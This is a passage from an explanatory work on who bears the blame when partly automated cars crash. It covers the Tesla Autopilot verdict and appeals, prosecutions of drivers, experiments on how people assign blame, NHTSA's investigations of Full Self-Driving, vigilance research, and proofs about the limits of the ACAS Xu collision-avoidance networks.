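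The $243 million total that newspapers usually give is a poor measure of how much the jurors blamed Tesla for the crash itself. They assigned McGee twice Tesla's share of the blame. The total also includes punitive damages, which are separate from that division of blame. Florida allows them only to punish conduct that shows a reckless disregard for human life. Tesla argues that the jurors were angry about other things, including Musk's statements and accusations that it had hidden crash data. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Bloom later sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations over data that it had told the plaintiffs did not exist.

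In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. She held that the evidence "more than supported" it and that Tesla had offered no new arguments (The Independent's *Judge orders Tesla to pay $243 million over fatal Autopilot crash*). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla, arguing that excessive punitive damages deter useful innovation. They asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million.

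The plaintiffs answered in September that the jury had heard enough evidence to conclude that Autopilot was defective and that McGee had been misled about its safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers added that liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). In November, Tesla again urged the court to vacate the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness had caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

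Other juries have sided with Tesla. In April 2023 a Los Angeles jury rejected a claim by Justine Hsu, whose Model S had swerved into a kerb on Autopilot. That October another Californian jury cleared Tesla over the death of Micah Lee, whose Model 3 had left a motorway and hit a tree. Lee had been drinking. Benavides and Angulo were more sympathetic plaintiffs, because they had never chosen to use Autopilot and had no control over how McGee used it. Tesla has settled several other cases before trial, including one over the death of a driver whose Model S hit a fire engine in California (Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death*). The verdicts therefore come from a small and unusual group of crashes and don't show what a typical jury would do.

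### Two prosecutions

Two American prosecutions over deaths involving automated driving ended with the person at the wheel accepting a conviction, while the company faced no charge.

Kevin Aziz Riad was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Gardena, near Los Angeles, in December 2019. The car left a motorway at 74 mph (119 km/h), ran a red light and hit a Honda Civic, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. Sensors indicated that Riad had a hand on the wheel, but nobody had touched the brake in the six minutes before the crash. He pleaded no contest to two counts of vehicular manslaughter, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to two years' probation. As in McGee's crash, the car did not stop for a signal that the driver was responsible for obeying.

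Uber employed Rafaela Vasquez to sit behind the wheel of a self-driving test car in Tempe, Arizona, and take over if something went wrong. On the night of 18 March 2018 the car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Vasquez had been looking down, and a television programme was streaming on her phone, though her lawyers denied that she was watching it. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation.

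The NTSB found that Uber's software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It kept reclassifying her, for instance from a vehicle to a bicycle, and each change disrupted its prediction of her path. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. They had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while the test system was driving. Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety practices as a contributing factor. A prosecutor had already decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber with a crime.

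Vasquez could foresee that a test car might fail, since that was the reason for her job. She could hardly have predicted this particular failure, but like Packin, she did not need to if she was watching the road. Uber could foresee that a person who watches a car drive itself night after night will sometimes stop paying attention, yet it made that person its main protection against an accident.

### The moral crumple zone

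Madeleine Clare Elish, who wrote the history of autopilots with Tim Hwang, thinks the human operator in such cases acts as a "moral crumple zone". The operator has limited control over the automated system but absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish and Hwang had earlier used the phrase "liability sponge" for much the same idea.

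Crashes in which a human was blamed are easy to find, but Elish's claim also requires evidence that people blame the human more than the human's control and knowledge justify. McGee is a poor example, because he had 11 seconds and knew what the car would do. Experiments are more useful, since researchers can change who made the mistake, or how much the driver could do, and keep the rest of the story the same.

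### When both the driver and the car make a mistake

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people about imaginary crashes that killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could override the first, and each could be a human or a machine. In some stories, the main driver was steering safely and the second swerved into the pedestrian. In others, the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the second failed to step in, so both made a mistake.

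When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver, and it made no significant difference whether it was a human or a machine. The scores in the 2018 preprint, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, were 53 for the human and 50 for the machine. When both made a mistake, people blamed the human more. In the second study, which used 382 people for this comparison, the human supervising a machine scored about 70 and the machine 59.5. (The machine's score combines ratings of the car and the company, and all the scores combine blame with causal responsibility.)

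A fully autonomous car that hit the pedestrian scored 75.6. When a human supervisor also failed to act, the machine scored 16 points lower for the same behaviour. People rated the two machines equally competent, so perceived competence does not explain the difference.

The effect disappeared in a third study, in which the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five. Even when a human was supervising, people put a good deal of blame on the machine. There is a case for blaming the human somewhat more than the machine in these stories, because a person can neglect the duty to supervise, whereas the machine has no choice about what it does. That argument does not apply to the company, whose engineers did have a choice.

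Awad and colleagues feared that juries with this tendency would be too lenient on the makers of partly automated cars, and suggested that national safety rules might work better than lawsuits. The Miami jury's division of blame fits their results, but its punitive damages do not look lenient. One reason may be that the jurors spent weeks hearing about Tesla's records, warnings and advertising, while the participants in the experiment had only a short story with no information about what the company knew.

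### Drivers who had little chance to react

In Awad and colleagues' stories, the human could presumably have stopped the car. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, asked about drivers who had little chance to stop it. They gave each of 250 people one of five stories, with 50 people per story. In every story, the car had driven itself successfully for a long time before it met a situation it could not handle and asked the driver to take over at once. The driver failed to do so, and the car crashed. Depending on the story, the driver had been paying attention, choosing a podcast, reading the news, thinking about dinner or thinking about a holiday.

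People put most of the responsibility on the driver. On a 100-point scale, they rated the manufacturer about 56 points lower than the driver and the car about 65 points lower. They blamed distracted drivers about 10 points more than attentive ones, and blame did not differ significantly between drivers who had deliberately picked up a distraction and drivers whose minds had wandered. People recognised that distracted drivers were less aware of the road and less able to take over, but this recognition had no detectable effect on how much they blamed them.

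It can be sensible to blame a distracted driver who was unable to react, because he may have been at fault for letting his attention slip earlier, just as John was for throwing away the instruction booklet. But this does not explain why people blamed daydreamers as much as drivers who decided to read the news. It is even worse at explaining why they put most of the responsibility on a driver who had been watching all along.

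Another explanation is that the story made the car look blameless. The car detected its own limit and signalled for help, so participants may have thought the system was working properly. This might be why the gap in blame between driver and maker was so much larger than in Awad and colleagues' second study. Participants may also have assumed that an attentive driver who failed to take over must have done something wrong.

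Research on drivers' reactions suggests that this assumption is too harsh. In the simulator study *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, 32 people used a Level 2 system that reached its limit in a bend, and all of them crossed into the oncoming lane. They reacted late partly because they had to get their hands back on the wheel. The study concluded that courts should reconsider what they expect of drivers in such cases. Unlike McGee, these drivers had almost no time to correct the car, so it would be unfair to put most of the blame on them.

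### An override as a reason for blame

People may blame a driver simply because he could have taken control. Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues tested this with cars, surgical robots, medical diagnosis and investment in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*. Dinerstein describes the study designs in *The Illusion of Control* (2024). In one study, 136 Norwegians read about a fully autonomous car, safer than human drivers, that swerved into traffic and severely injured two people. Half of them learned that the car had a manual mode, which its owner had chosen not to use. This half condemned the owner more and held the manufacturer less liable than the other half did.

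A further study, with 454 Americans, suggested two reasons. If a car had a manual mode, people were more inclined to think that the owner had caused the accident and to imagine that he could have prevented it. The effect remained even when they learned that the machine was less likely than a human to make a mistake. This is hard to justify, because an owner who lets a safer machine drive has made the careful choice, just as switching on the autopilot would have been the careful choice for the pilot in *Klein*. It would be fair to blame the owner only if he had reason to think that the machine was about to fail.

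However, participants in these studies still held the manufacturer more liable than the owner, with or without a manual mode. So people do not always put most of the blame on the nearest human. It seems to matter whether they think that person was supposed to be supervising. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, a paper from November 2026, cites research consistent with this. In work by Zhai and colleagues that it cites, people blamed humans less as automation increased, partly because the humans seemed to have less control. In another study it cites, people still gave some responsibility to the occupants of fully automated cars, who had no direct control, partly because they expected the occupants to foresee possible harm.

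The experiments support Elish's claim best for supervised driving systems. People blame a supervising driver even when they recognise that he could do little, and a human's presence reduces the blame on the machine and its maker. The support is weaker for fully autonomous cars and for crashes in which only the machine made a mistake. The experiments also cannot show that companies design their systems to shift blame, but Elish's claim does not depend on this.

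Carmakers may still benefit from adding a manual mode or keeping a driver behind the wheel to supervise, because they can expect the public to blame them less after a crash, whether or not the driver could have taken over in time. Buyers also want a manual mode. In a survey of 97 Americans that Dinerstein describes, most preferred an autonomous car that had one, even though it cost 10% more and the car drove better on its own.

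## Tesla's Full Self-Driving and the driver who must watch it

Tesla sells Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, on the condition that a driver stays behind the wheel, watches the road and corrects the car's mistakes. FSD is a supervised driving system (Level 2), like the Autopilot that McGee was using in Key Largo, but it also stops for traffic lights, turns at junctions and changes lanes without a command from the driver. Its mistakes are also harder to foresee. McGee knew that his car would run the stop sign unless he braked, but a driver who has watched FSD stop at a thousand red lights may have no way of knowing that it will run the next one.

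### From camera images to a path

In the 2019 Autopilot software, neural networks found lane lines and vehicles in the camera images, and mostly hand-written code determined how the car responded to them. An end-to-end system combines these steps. It takes in camera images and information such as the car's speed and route, and outputs either a path for the next few seconds or the steering and pedal commands themselves.

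Training on recorded driving adjusts all the weights together, from those that process the pixels to those that produce the path. If stopping at red lights brings the network's path closer to the human driver's, training will tend to produce a network that stops at them, even though no engineer adds a separate rule about red lights.

In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues at the chipmaker Nvidia described an early example, a network of about 250,000 weights trained to steer using some 72 hours of recorded driving. People mostly keep to the middle of the lane, so the recordings contained few examples of how to get back there. A network that drifted a little would receive images unlike those it had trained on, and might then steer worse and drift further. The engineers therefore added a camera on each side of the central one and paired the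 off-centre images with steering that would bring the car back.

Tesla switched to end-to-end driving on city streets with version 12 of FSD, which reached ordinary customers in early 2024. Tesla said in the release notes that a single network trained on millions of video clips had replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code. It made the same switch for motorway driving later that year.

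Tesla has described the system in talks and regulatory documents but has not published its full design or training data. Tesla's *Article 39*, a document supporting its application for European approval, describes eight cameras and a neural network that imitates good human driving. It lists obedience to traffic rules and signals among the "emergent properties" of this training. Tesla calls the method "incompatible with traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations" and asks for several exemptions, including one that would let the car exceed the detected speed limit to keep up with traffic. No single sentence describes FSD the way "it holds the speed I set" describes cruise control.

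### Why knowing the design does not tell a driver what the car will do

A driver could understand all of this and still be unable to predict what her car will do at the next junction. She would know how the network came to drive like a person, but not which features of the scene it relies on. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, imagine a network trained on images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can match the recordings by braking when the light is on, without responding to the pedestrian in the road. It would then fail in real driving, where the light stays off until something else applies the brakes. An engineer who suspects a particular shortcut can test for it, but a driver cannot find it by watching the car behave correctly.

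The output can also change a great deal when the scene changes only slightly. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) describes a testing program that searched for such cases. It found a road image for which a steering network correctly turned left, and a slightly darker version for which it turned right, towards the guardrail. That network was far smaller than Tesla's, and the researchers were looking for failures, so we can't infer from this example how often FSD does this. But it shows why handling a bend yesterday is weaker evidence that a learned controller will handle it today than it would be for cruise control. Åström and Murray could prove that cruise control reaches its set speed for any weight of car and any hill on which the speed settles, but nobody has a comparable proof for FSD.

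Some situations are too rare for the training data to cover well. Tesla argues that its fleet solves this problem because it drives half a million miles every three and a half minutes. In a post that NHTSA later questioned, Tesla claimed that FSD can therefore react safely to "whatever strange scenario you encounter, no matter how rare". The argument has some force, since at that rate the fleet covers about 200 million miles a day and would meet a once-in-10-million-miles event about 20 times daily. But Tesla still has to find the recordings of those events, and they have to show a person responding well. Where no recording is close enough, the network's behaviour depends on how it generalises from its training examples. Predicting that behaviour is then difficult for the same reason as with Bellot and colleagues' medical AI, whose past choices were consistent with two opposite decisions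 about new patients.

Software updates can make a driver's knowledge of her car out of date, a problem that a thermostat's owner never has. She may learn over several months that the car hesitates at a certain roundabout, and then a new version arrives overnight and it no longer does. Most updates presumably improve the driving, but she may no longer know where to be careful. NHTSA has noticed that Tesla's internal documents often contain the word "regressions", which software engineers normally use for something that worked before a change and no longer does.

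### Red lights and wrong lanes

NHTSA opened investigation PE25012 on 7 October 2025. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths, among an estimated 2,882,566 cars. That is about one reported incident for every 50,000 cars, but the true rate is probably higher because many drivers who correct a mistake in time will not report it.

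Most of the reports fall into two groups. In one, cars failed to stop at a red light or to stay stopped. Six of these cars drove into the junction and crashed, and four of the crashes injured people. At least some of the cars seem to have stopped completely and then set off while the light was still red. In the other group, cars entered oncoming lanes, crossed double yellow lines or tried to turn into a road despite wrong-way signs. Some drivers complained that the car had given no warning of what it was about to do.

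The cars that stopped first are the most troubling for a supervising driver, because once her car has stopped at a red light, she has good reason to think it has detected the light. If it then accelerates at an ordinary 2 m/s², it travels 5 m in about 2.2 seconds and may by then be in the path of crossing traffic.

Several of the incidents happened at a single junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem there. These incidents show that an unexpected error need not be random. A driver arriving for the first time, unable to compare the reports, could not have foreseen the error, but Tesla and NHTSA could have foreseen this kind of error there by comparing them.

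NHTSA says that the driver of a Level 2 car "remains fully responsible at all times", including for obeying traffic laws, but also that it will examine whether unexpected manoeuvres "forestall the driver's supervision". These positions are consistent if the first concerns the driver's role and the second concerns whether anyone could perform it. In a letter of 3 December, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA asked Tesla to assess, for each crash, whether an attentive driver could have intervened, and to supply a timeline starting 30 seconds before the violation. By then the agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from manufacturers and four media reports. The investigation still appears to be a preliminary evaluation, the stage at which NHTSA looks into whether there may be a defect.

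### Glare, fog and dust

A separate inquiry, which has gone further, began in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. It concerns degradation detection, which should detect when the cameras' view is poor and alert the driver. Tesla began removing radar from its system in mid-2021, so FSD now depends on cameras to detect the road ahead.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions such as glare, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the impact. Tesla judged that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes. It began developing that update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. Tesla also described gaps in how it labelled its data, and NHTSA believes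 these gaps may have led Tesla to under-report such crashes.

On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, numbered EA26002. The analysis focuses on whether FSD can detect reduced visibility and alert the driver with enough time to respond (NHTSA, 2026). According to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, the upgrade means the agency has found enough to suggest that the problem may be real and significant. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that the analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars and that this step typically precedes a recall.

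Most drivers know that glare can blind a camera, but they cannot easily tell when it has, because the car may keep driving smoothly. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla on 2 July, raises the possibility that the drivers in the nine crashes did not know that the system was impaired or that they had to intervene. The agency asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It also asks how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust Tesla used to train its detection software, and requests everything connected with an internal document called "Radar Saves Us".

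The letter quotes 15 public statements by Tesla and Elon Musk and asks whether each is accurate. In one, Musk wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions", replying to a post about its trouble with fog, rain and direct sun. In another, he praised a video of a driver making espresso while on the road and leaning back out of reach of the wheel. Like Musk's remarks before the Key Largo crash, these statements are better evidence of what Tesla should have expected from drivers than of what any particular driver believed.

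Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. The engineering analysis is still open, and NHTSA has not announced a resulting recall.

### Safer on average

Tesla's main reply to such reports is that cars using FSD crash less often. Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025) gives the company's North American figures of 715 major collisions in more than 3.6 billion miles with FSD, or one in about 5.1 million. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* gives slightly later figures for people driving without FSD.

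| Driving | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| Tesla with FSD and a supervising driver | 5.1 million |
| Tesla driven manually, with active safety features such as emergency braking | 2.2 million |
| Tesla driven manually, without those features | 855,000 |
| US average, by Tesla's estimate | 660,000 to 699,000 |

Tesla has used the last row to claim that FSD has seven times fewer major collisions, and company leaders have called it ten times safer. The comparison is poor, for reasons that US senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal set out in a letter (Senator Markey's office, 2026). Tesla counted crashes in which its airbags deployed, but took its national figure from crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed away, a broader category. It compared its own cars with a much older national fleet. It also counted a crash as involving FSD only if the system was on within the last five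 seconds, whereas NHTSA's reporting order uses 30 seconds. If a driver grabbed the wheel six seconds before a crash because the car had put him in danger, Tesla would not count the crash as involving FSD.

Marco Benedetti of the University of Michigan corrected for the first objection by comparing airbag crashes only with other airbag crashes. This cut the advantage from ten times to about three, according to Electrek's summary of a Reuters investigation. The lower figure still compares Teslas averaging 4.1 years old with a fleet averaging 12.8 years. The safety researcher Phil Koopman calls Tesla's report "marketing puffery" in *New Tesla FSD safety data*.

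Tesla accepts that the assumptions behind its national estimate could make it too high or too low, and describes the comparison with its own manually driven cars as the most direct. That comparison is better because the cars and recording equipment are similar. In its European application, the company reports that major collisions were 40% to 69% less frequent with FSD than with manual driving and active safety, depending on the type of road. But it admits that it could not control for weather, traffic, time of day or the complexity of the situation. If drivers switch FSD off in heavy rain, for example, the added danger raises the collision rate for manual driving. FSD with a supervising driver may well be safer than the same driver alone, but we can't tell from these figures by how much.

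If Tesla's figure of one major collision in 5.1 million miles is exactly right, an owner who drives 12,000 miles a year with FSD on would expect one in about 425 years. Tesla's customers drove nearly 2 billion miles with FSD in 2025, so the company could expect about 390 major collisions that year. It could plan for them, insure against them and look for patterns. A low average makes it sensible to use the system, but even knowing that average, neither Tesla nor the owner could predict which cars would crash, or at which junctions.

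The figure also describes the car and the driver together. Imagine that the system makes one dangerous error every 50,000 miles and drivers catch 99% of them:

50,000 ÷ 0.01 = 5 million miles per collision

Now imagine that the system improves tenfold, to one dangerous error every 500,000 miles, but that drivers pay less attention and catch only 90%:

500,000 ÷ 0.1 = 5 million miles per collision

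The collision rate is the same in each case, so a buyer cannot use it to work out how often she will have to intervene. In the first case, about four in five owners driving 12,000 miles a year would see no dangerous error in a given year. The chance of such an error on a ten-mile trip would be 1 in 5,000. Even if she knew that number precisely, she would still have to watch the car on every trip, because she would not know which trip would have the error.

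### Watching a car that rarely makes a mistake

People are bad at this kind of watching. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Mackworth had people spend two hours watching a pointer that moved round a blank dial in small steps and occasionally made a double step. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that.

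People seem to get worse at noticing a machine's failures when it performs steadily. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), people operated a simple flight simulator while an automatic system monitored the engines and sometimes missed a fault. They noticed about a third of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant, and more than 80% when it kept changing. That system failed far more often than FSD does, and the participants had other tasks, so the percentages do not apply to driving. The direction of the effect is still worrying for a car that drives well week after week.

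*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), by Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, describes a test-track experiment that comes closer to FSD. People supervised a car that drove itself almost perfectly for half an hour. Then the vehicle in front moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a large bag, and the test car did not react. Of the 76 drivers, 21 crashed while looking at the object, even though they had received reminders to watch the road or instructions about the system's limits. The reminders did keep drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. The researchers concluded that the drivers who crashed had seen the obstacle but expected the car to deal with it. The driver who waits to see whether her adaptive cruise control will brake makes the same mistake.

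*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collects response times from 129 studies. Drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take over, and the averages in individual experiments ranged from under one second to almost 20. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly when using a handheld device. In most of these studies, the car signalled the driver to take over. A driver whose car pulls away while the light is still red gets no such signal. She has to notice the movement, decide that it is a mistake and brake, all in a little over two seconds. She might manage it if her foot is over the brake and her eyes are on the light, but it would be unreasonable to count on every driver to do so.

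Tesla relies on a cabin camera to keep drivers attentive. If a driver keeps looking away, the car gives escalating warnings and eventually slows to a stop. Tesla reports that only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes with FSD came within seven seconds of an attention warning, but that is still nearly 13 million lane changes. One exemption Tesla wants in Europe would let the car begin a manoeuvre while it is warning the driver about distraction.

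The camera also has limits. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reports that, according to the owner's manual, visual monitoring does not activate in poor light or if sunglasses hide the driver's eyes. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two police officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on, but they had not confirmed this. Even a camera that worked perfectly would not have detected the problem in Victor and colleagues' experiment, because the drivers were looking straight at the obstacle.

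A driver who sleeps or reads messages is to blame for much the same reason as McGee. He knows that the car can make dangerous mistakes, and he can watch the road without knowing which one is coming. An attentive driver whose car suddenly pulls out on red could foresee this kind of error but not this instance of it, and had perhaps two seconds to correct it. A traffic court might still convict her, but she had less time to look and brake than Packin did. Tesla has the reports and recordings and can change the software, so more of the blame for her crash belongs to the company, particularly if it already knew of similar errors.

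### Katy: who pressed the accelerator?

All of this assumes that FSD was driving. On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 went straight on at a junction near Katy, Texas, where traffic has to turn right. It crashed through the front of a house, killing Martha Avila, 76, who was inside. Local authorities first reported that the car's automated driving system had been on. The driver, Michael Butler, who was making a food delivery, said he had switched on FSD while changing the music and had then "passed out", according to Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026).

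The car's data suggested that FSD had not caused the crash. Within days Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, announced that Butler had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down, and that the car had reached 73 mph. The NTSB reported the same override on 15 July. Covering Katy News' *NTSB Confirms Tesla Driver Overrode Full Self-Driving Before Fatal Katy-Area Crash* quotes the agency's finding that the pedal was at 100% and the speed above 70 mph. The street's speed limit was 30 mph, and nobody had touched the brake in the final minutes.

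Avila's family sued Butler and Tesla for negligence on 24 June. Prosecutors charged Butler with manslaughter on 1 July, and a court set bond at $150,000. The NTSB's report is preliminary and does not give a probable cause.

Baker blamed a stuck cruise control, but nobody had a record of what the throttle, pedals and switches had done, so the Kansas court had to infer what had happened. In Katy, investigators could use the car's log to separate the driver's pedal inputs from the software's commands. If the log is right, the learned controller's unpredictability had little to do with the speed at which the car hit the house, because pressing the accelerator overrode the controller.

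But the log records the pedal's position, not Butler's condition. If he lost consciousness without warning and his foot fell on the accelerator, he may have an excuse close to Aristotle's excuse of force, since the movement was not up to him. If he had felt ill beforehand and kept driving, he may be to blame for that decision. Manslaughter in Texas requires recklessness, so the difference could decide the criminal case. The log also does not settle whether Tesla should have designed the car to respond to a fully pressed accelerator on a residential street at more than twice the speed limit. One reason for this design is that a driver sometimes has to accelerate out of danger, and the override gives him control.

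Drivers sometimes press the wrong pedal, and their sincere accounts can be mistaken. On 4 December 2026 NHTSA closed a petition about sudden acceleration in about 2.2 million Teslas and found that driver error, such as pressing the wrong pedal, was the likely cause (Teslarati's *Tesla gets a big win regarding 2.2 million vehicle sudden acceleration recall*). Logs can also clear a driver if they show that the software steered or accelerated without the driver's input.

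A driver who blames FSD for a crash may have trouble getting evidence of what the software did. The two senators complain that Tesla regularly withholds details of FSD crashes from the public versions of its federal reports as confidential business information. In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson (2026) raised the same concern about redacted records of three more deaths in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*. The NTSB investigated the Katy crash, but it does not investigate most crashes, so a driver may have to depend on the company he is accusing for the evidence.

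## Aircraft collision avoidance: a learned controller with proven limits

Some learned controllers are small enough for engineers to prove limits on what they do, although nobody has a proof of what Tesla's Full Self-Driving will do at a junction. The best-studied of these small controllers is a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft.

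### From a table to 45 small networks

ACAS Xu uses seven inputs. Five describe the encounter as seen from above: the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), its direction from the drone, its heading, its speed and the drone's own speed. The other two are the system's previous advisory and the time until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in height. Every second, the system gives one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", which means that no turn is needed, or a weak (1.5° a second) or strong (3° a second) turn to the left or right.

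The system originally looked up its advisories in a table. To build it, engineers described mathematically how aircraft move and how bad collisions and needless alerts are, and a program used that description to calculate a score for every advisory in every situation. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) wanted to replace the table because it was too large for the computers already certified for use in aircraft, and certifying new ones is slow and expensive. Even after engineers had thinned it out by a factor of 180, the table covered 120 million situations and took up more than 2 GB.

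Julian and colleagues trained a neural network to reproduce the scores. It needed only 2.4 MB but took 50 times as long as the table to produce an advisory. They then trained 45 small networks instead, one for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Only one network runs for each situation, so the set is slightly faster than the table. In 10 million simulated encounters, the networks allowed 1.45 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters, compared with 1.47 for the table. However, the networks reversed the direction of a turn a little more often.

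### Proving something for every input

A simulation tests one encounter at a time, so ten million good results don't rule out a failure in some encounter between the ones tested. A proof can cover every encounter in a region at once, such as all those in which the intruder is within a certain distance, almost straight ahead and flying towards the drone.

A tiny network with one input, x, shows how this works. Suppose x can be anything from 0 to 1, and the network calculates

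h1 = max(0, x − 0.5)

h2 = max(0, 0.5 − x)

y = h1 + h2

The function max(0, …), called a ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Each of the 45 networks contains 300 ReLUs. Suppose the system is safe as long as y never exceeds 0.75.

The quickest method is to follow the lowest and highest possible values through the network. Since x − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, h1 lies between 0 and 0.5. The same is true of h2, so y lies between 0 and 1. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove that y stays below 0.75. y could equal 1 only if h1 and h2 were both 0.5 at once, but h1 is 0.5 only when x is 1, and h2 is 0.5 only when x is 0.

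Splitting the range at 0.5 solves the problem:

- If x is between 0 and 0.5, h1 is 0 and h2 is 0.5 − x, so y is between 0 and 0.5.
- If x is between 0.5 and 1, h2 is 0 and h1 is x − 0.5, so y is again between 0 and 0.5.

These two cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 0.5 and the network is safe.

On each side of the split, every ReLU is either "on" and passes its number through, or "off" and gives 0, which leaves only linear arithmetic. But each extra ReLU can double the number of cases. Two ReLUs have four combinations of on and off, ten have 1,024, and 300 have about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than any computer could check. Many combinations can't occur (h1 and h2 are never both on), and a good method avoids checking most of the others. But Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the problem is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast on every network.

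Their method, Reluplex, searches for an input that breaks the property. It treats the network as a set of linear equations plus the ReLUs, and extends the simplex algorithm, a standard way of solving linear problems. The search may at first give a ReLU an output that does not match its input. It then corrects these mismatches one by one, and splits a ReLU into its on and off cases only after correcting it five times. It also keeps tightening the bounds on every number in the network. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting about 10% of the ReLUs, the bounds determined whether each of the others was on or off. If the search finds an input that satisfies all the constraints, that input is a counterexample. If every case ends in a contradiction, no such input exists and the property is proved.

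### What the proofs found

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on a single network and some on most or all of the 45.

| Situation | Required output | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower | "Clear of conflict" scores better than a set threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| 2. The same | "Clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 | 23 hours |
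| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching | A turn | 42 | Proved | 8 hours |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, flying the same way but slower | A turn | 42 | Proved | 3 hours |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| 6. Intruder far enough away | Clear of conflict | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation | No strong turn | 1 | No answer | |
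| 8. Large vertical separation, last advisory weak left | Clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |
| 9. Intruder near, last advisory weak right | Strong left | 1 | Proved | 28 hours |
| 10. Intruder far away, last advisory strong left | Clear of conflict | 1 | Proved | 6 hours |

The counterexample to property 8 was a real error, because the network's advisory for that input was inconsistent with the table. Simulations had already suggested a discrepancy of this kind, and Katz and colleagues expected retraining to correct it. The 35 failures of property 2 were less serious. The networks tend to repeat their last advisory, even when the intruder is far away, and the researchers decided that this was acceptable. Property 2 was stricter than what they wanted, which shows that the usefulness of a proof depends on which property is chosen.

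Reluplex also rounds numbers as it calculates. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated error and corrected it when it grew too large, but acknowledged that this does not fully guarantee the results.

### A correct advisory can still end in a collision

Each of these properties concerns a single advisory, and a good advisory may come too late. In property 3, the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet (about 460 to 550 m) ahead and the two aircraft are closing at more than 1,900 feet (590 m) a second, so they will meet in less than a second. A strong turn moves the drone only about 7 metres sideways in that time, so proving that it will receive a turning advisory gives little assurance that it will avoid a collision.

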